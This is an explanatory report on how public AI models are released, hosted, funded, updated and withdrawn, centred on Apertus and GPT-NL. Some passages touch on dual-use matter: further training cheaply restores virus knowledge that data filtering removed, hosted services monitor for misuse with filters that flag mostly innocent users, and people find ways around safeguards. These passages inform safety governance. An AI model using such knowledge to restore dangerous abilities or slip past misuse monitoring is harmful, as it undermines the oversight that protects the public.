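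Specialised models can also be dangerous at a modest size. Biology is the clearest case, because some models learn from protein sequences rather than ordinary text, and their developers usually publish the weights. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing virus data from the training set weakened such models on viruses and left their other abilities largely intact. Further training on the missing data cheaply restored the lost ability, even in the largest model they tested. Filtering the training data is therefore a poor reason by itself to publish a biology model that could do serious harm. A controlled licence for a few laboratories or a hosted service with vetted users would be safer.

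A model built to find flaws in software is harder to judge, because the people who defend a hospital's network need the same skill as the people who attack it. The funder could give defenders access several months before a wider release, so they can fix the flaws the model finds.

If Portugal's navy adapts Amália with its own documents, people may be able to extract parts of those documents from the adapted weights. The navy can keep that version on its own machines while the general model stays public under Apache 2.0.

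### What a hosted service can and can't control

Hosted-only release gives a developer the most control. Casper and colleagues write that it lets the developer check who its customers are, monitor for misuse, and repair or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI, for example, has found foreign influence campaigns among its users. The developer can also enforce its terms without going to court, by closing accounts.

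A typical service checks each request before passing it to the model, then checks the answer before showing it to the user. It stores both for a while so that staff or software can spot patterns that aren't visible in a single message, such as one account asking for 500 versions of the same bank letter.

Misuse is rare, so even an accurate filter can flag mostly innocent conversations. Suppose, for illustration, that a public chatbot has 100,000 conversations a day, that 10 of them are real attempts at misuse, and that a filter wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If the filter catches 94% of the misuse, about the rate PLLuM's harmful-content classifier achieved, it would flag about 9 real cases and 1,000 innocent ones every day. Staff who review the flagged conversations would spend nearly all their time on innocent ones.

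People may ask a hosted model about an illness, a debt or a violent partner, so reading their questions is sensitive even when a private company does it. If a ministry runs the service, the state is reading its citizens' questions, including questions about the government. A dissident or a journalist could reasonably refuse to use it. With downloaded weights, a newspaper can run the model on its own computer and nobody else sees the questions.

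Some rules would reduce the problem, and a funder can put them in the agreement before launch:

- Staff read conversations only after an account has drawn repeated flags.
- The operator deletes everything else after a fixed time, say 30 days.
- A suspended user gets a reason and can appeal to someone outside the team.
- Police and ministries need a court order to see conversations, and the operator publishes how many it received.
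- Casual users of the chat website don't have to identify themselves, while companies that send thousands of requests through the API do.

The operator can also close the service, which cuts off users who have broken no rules. In July 2026 DoNews' *Meta将于7月6日下线Llama API服务* (2026) reported that Meta was about to shut down the preview of its hosted Llama service. Meta pointed developers to other companies that ran the same models, which was possible only because the weights were public. Users of a hosted-only model could not have moved to another provider of the same model.

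Hosting a model doesn't remove every risk, because users still find ways around the safeguards and a thief or an employee can leak the weights. The strongest objection to hosting an ordinary national model is that a suspended user can download a better one the same day. The extra control is worthwhile mainly for frontier and specialised models.

A project can also divide the model's abilities between the two forms of release. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect a model trained on filtered data to a database of sensitive knowledge, but only for trusted users. A health ministry could publish the filtered model's weights for everyone and run the connected version for its own virologists. It would then need to identify and monitor a few dozen specialists instead of the whole country.

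## Hosting, updating and withdrawing the model

A licence gives people the right to run a model. They still need a computer that can run it and someone to maintain the computer, and both cost money every year. A project also has to plan for faults found after release and for when a hosted service closes.

### What it costs to run a model

The town chatbot in the earlier example handles 1,000 conversations a day of 2,000 tokens each, or 730 million tokens a year. The town can run the model itself or pay a company by the token.

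The size of the machine needed depends mostly on memory, because the GPUs have to hold all the weights while the model runs. Uncompressed, the small model takes up 16 gigabytes and the large one 140, plus space for the conversations in progress. The Swiss AI Initiative's sample command for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 spreads it over four GPUs. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on personal computers, lists lower minimums of 12 gigabytes for the small version of the first Apertus and 32 for the large one, but these are enough only if the weights are compressed.

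The table assumes that the town buys a €4,000 workstation for the small model or a €50,000 server with four GPUs for the large one, and keeps it for four years. The workstation draws an average of 300 watts and the server 1.5 kilowatts, and electricity costs €0.25 per kilowatt-hour. An employee whose post costs €100,000 a year spends half a day a week on either machine.

| Yearly cost | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
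|---|---|---|
| Machine | €1,000 | €12,500 |
| Electricity | €660 | €3,290 |
| Staff time | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Total if the town buys | about €11,700 | about €25,800 |
| Total if it rents one GPU or four, day and night, at €2 an hour each | about €27,500 | about €80,100 |

A per-token service costs far less at this scale. Gosign, a German IT firm, lists Apertus at €1.25 for input and €2.00 for output, presumably per million tokens. If three quarters of the tokens are input, the town would pay about €1,050 a year, a twenty-fifth of the cost of its own large model.

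The service is cheaper because many customers share its machines. *Behind the scenes* (Jourdan, 2026) describes how one public service launched Apertus and kept its GPUs 70 to 80% busy by processing many requests together. The town's server would be idle most of the day and all night. If 25 towns shared one server and it could keep up with demand during office hours, each would pay roughly what the per-token service charges.

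The town could also compress the large model to 4 bits per weight, as the Lisbon researchers did with their Portuguese chatbot. It would then fit on a single-GPU machine costing perhaps €12,000, which brings the yearly total down to about €14,000. Most of that is staff time, which cheaper hardware doesn't reduce. When Apertus 1.5 came out, its users had to install the developers' modified copies of two standard programs, and somebody had to check both the originals and the copies for security fixes.

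Privacy is a better reason than price for a small organisation to run its own model. Even then, it should check whether a hosted service would meet its legal duties. Gosign, for example, offers hosted Apertus with the confidentiality terms that German criminal law requires for professional secrets, such as those held by doctors and lawyers.

### How Apertus reaches people without their own hardware

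Several organisations host Apertus, and they pay for the hosting in different ways. Swisscom runs the model on its Swiss AI Platform, which it sells to businesses. The supercomputing centre CSCS offers version 1.5 to its users and, through them, to Swiss academics. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton added the model to its assistant, Lumo.

People elsewhere mostly rely on the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit service that Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) compares to a water or electricity company. "Inference" means running a trained model to get answers from it. The Utility has a chat website and an API, and also hosts other public models, including EuroLLM and Spain's ALIA. In its first week it had more than 15,000 users and six computing partners in five countries, according to Public AI's newsletter.

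The partners donate the computing. Jourdan describes the largest early contribution, $124,000 in credits from Amazon's cloud company AWS for 24 GPUs over three months. That is about $2.40 per GPU hour if the machines ran the whole time. The team planned for about 2,500 simultaneous users. When the AWS arrangement ended in November 2025, the Utility began using servers backed by the chip maker Intel, which run models of around 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors instead of GPUs.

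The Utility was free to use when Hugging Face added it to its list of hosts. But the service doesn't guarantee availability, so a town can try Apertus there but shouldn't rely on it to run a chatbot. AWS says a public service matters at launch because organisations want to try a model before they commit to hosting it. AWS sells hosting, so it gains when they commit, but the point still holds.

### Should public money pay for running the model?

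Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* that governments should pay to run open models as well as train them. They call published weights "inert" because few people have the computers and engineers to use them. A government that pays only for training may therefore produce a model that mainly serves organisations that already have both.

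They also argue that scattered hosting slows improvement. A company with a popular closed model can see where it fails and train the next version accordingly. When hundreds of organisations each run their own copy of an open model, nobody collects that information. The Swiss experience supports this. The developers used no conversations with users to train Apertus 1.5, and *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) reports that they got their first direct feedback from real-world use through the Lumo partnership, a year after the first release.

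Companies already host open models cheaply, which is an argument against public hosting. Tan and colleagues reply that a company can stop at any time, and give the example of Alibaba ending free access to its coding tool Qwen Code in April 2026. Their reply is convincing for free services and for models whose licence the owner can revoke. It is weaker for a model under Apache 2.0, because another company can host the same weights. Donated computing can also end, as the AWS credits did.

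The case for public hosting is strongest when no company finds a model worth hosting. That may well be true of a model for Lao or Khmer, and in June 2026 no commercial provider on Hugging Face offered the PLLuM base model. If a model is popular, part of the subsidy would go to companies that could have paid for hosting themselves. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Meta and other large firms would benefit from publicly funded hosting. They also say that governments needn't find new money, since they could redirect some of what they already spend on AI services.

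Tan, the paper's lead author, is arguing for funding the kind of service that Tan's employer, Public AI, provides through the Utility. Hosting costs little compared with training. Running 24 GPUs all year takes about 210,000 GPU hours, or 3.5% of the 6 million that the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus needed. The two figures are for different chips, so the percentage is only a guide, but a funder could reserve a few per cent of the training budget for each year of hosting.

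### What a developer can't undo

If a developer learns that its published model repeats a patient's medical history, it can take the files down, publish a corrected version and warn the users it knows about, but it can't delete copies already downloaded. People downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year, according to *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026).

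The French data protection authority, CNIL, holds in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* that people have rights over the training data and over the model itself, unless the model counts as anonymous. A developer must accept a simple written or spoken request, name a contact and have a procedure for handling requests. An opinion article published by the privacy association IAPP points out that removing someone from the dataset does not change models already trained, and might not change what the next one produces.

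#### The Apertus output filter

The Apertus developers planned to deal with this by filtering the model's answers. In the use policy for the first version, quoted on the Open Source Initiative's forum, they promised to provide a regularly updated file of "hash values". A hash is a code that a computer calculates from a piece of text and can't easily turn back into the text. Such a filter would normally work like this:

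1. A woman called Anna Muster asks the developers to remove her personal data.
2. They calculate the hash of her name and add it to the file.
3. Everyone who runs Apertus downloads the latest file every six months.
4. Before showing an answer, each user's software calculates the hash of every short run of words and removes any that match the file.

A 300-word answer contains fewer than 1,200 runs of one to four words, and a computer can check them all against the file of hashed names in a fraction of a second. But if Anna Muster asked to be removed, the filter would miss "A. Muster" unless the developers also added that form, and it would remove every other Anna Muster from the answers. Anyone with the file could also hash common names and compare the results with it, which would reveal who had asked to be removed.

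The output filter doesn't seem to exist. In late July 2026, almost eleven months after the first release, the page for the large base model, Swiss AI's *Apertus-70B-2509*, still had the sentence "Currently no output filter is provided" and a request to check back regularly. The page for Apertus 1.5 had the same sentence. On 20 November, the front page of the project's website listed 1.5 as the current version and didn't mention a filter.

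The developers have also changed how they plan to handle deletion requests. They now say they will update the filters on their training data and publish new weights at least twice a year, and they urge users to switch to the new weights every six months. An auditor should check whether the developers still promise the file in the 1.5 edition of the use policy.

New weights could be a better remedy than a filter, since users would have nothing extra to install. But it isn't clear that the first update removed anyone's data. The developers trained Apertus 1.5 further from the first version's weights, so it started with anything the first version had learned about Anna Muster. Further training may have weakened that information, but nobody can count on that. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), published to comply with the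 AI Act, reports that version 1.5 used the same personal-data filter as version 1 and the same list of opted-out websites, dating from January 2025. Perhaps nobody had asked for removal by the time of version 1.5. The project could settle this by publishing how many removal requests it has received and what it did about each.

During training, the developers skip about one token in fifty when they score the model's predictions. This makes it hard for the model to memorise passages longer than about 50 tokens word for word. It protects newspaper articles better than patients' details, because a name and an illness take up only a few tokens.

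The next chance to remove data properly is Apertus 2, which should arrive in "months, not years", according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). If the developers train it from scratch on updated data, the old text will be gone. Users will still have to switch to the new model, and firms that have fine-tuned an earlier version will have to repeat their training and safety tests, so some will keep using the old one.

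Meanwhile, the developers could send a private list of removal requests, under contract, to the organisations that host Apertus. The Utility already filters personal data, and Jourdan reports that its safety checks add only 5 to 8% to the response time. Filtering against the list would protect Anna Muster where most casual users meet the model, and the developers would not have to publish a file that others could search for her name.

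#### Telling users about a change

The Apertus team can email a warning to people who clicked "Agree" on the official page, but not to people who got the weights elsewhere. TNO can reach every GPT-NL licensee.

A warning alone doesn't oblige anyone to act, so a developer with a controlled licence should also require licensees to install a replacement within, say, 90 days and confirm in writing that they have deleted the old copy. That is practical with 50 licensees, but with thousands the developer would spend much of its time chasing confirmations.

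Developers of freely downloadable models can at least make the correction easy to find by adding a line at the top of the old version's page. Three days after Apertus 1.5 came out, the description on the first version's page still had instructions to wait for the filter and didn't mention the newer weights.

### When a hosted model goes off

Users of a hosted model get corrections automatically, but they can also lose access suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the American company Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that an export control order received that afternoon barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using them. Anthropic cut off everyone to be sure of complying, but kept its other models running.

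A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). The department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

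The episode revived a Dutch argument about dependence on American suppliers. Within five days, two members of parliament, Oualhadj and El Boujdaini, sent the government questions about it. The state secretary for economic affairs answered them on 31 August (Aerdts (2026), in *Antwoord op vragen van de leden Oualhadj en El Boujdaini*). El Boujdaini also co-wrote the June motion in support of GPT-NL.

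GPT-NL is a much weaker model than Fable, so it could not have replaced it for most of Fable's users. A public model can keep a simpler service running, such as a town's chatbot or a ministry's translation tool, if someone has already tested it for that job. An organisation that starts looking for a substitute on the day of the shutdown probably won't find one before access returns.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't end dependence on American companies if the model runs on their servers. The Utility put much of its early Apertus traffic through AWS in Zurich, and a US order might have applied there too. But it was also sending traffic to Exoscale in Austria and the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany, so it could run the same files elsewhere. Users of a hosted-only model can't move it to another host, so its funding agreement should require a notice period before any planned closure,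 as well as the archive copy.

### A yearly check

Someone named in the funding agreement should go through these six items every year, before the funder sets its next budget.

| Item | What to record | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Registered downloaders, active API accounts, and organisations that would lose a service if the model disappeared | Nobody outside the project has used the model for a year, or an important user has no fallback |
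| Versions | Which versions people still run, and whether each old page links to the newest weights | A promised release is late, or many users remain on a version with a known fault |
| Complaints | The number, the subject and the time taken to answer | The same fault appears in two versions running |
| Removal requests | The date of each request, and the release or filter that dealt with it | A request is older than the latest release and the model still repeats the data |
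| Security fixes | The version of every program needed to run the model, including the project's own modified copies | A published fix is missing after 30 days |
| Remaining budget | Months of hosting left at current use, and the date any donated computing ends | Less than a year remains: find another host, or announce a closing date and help users move |
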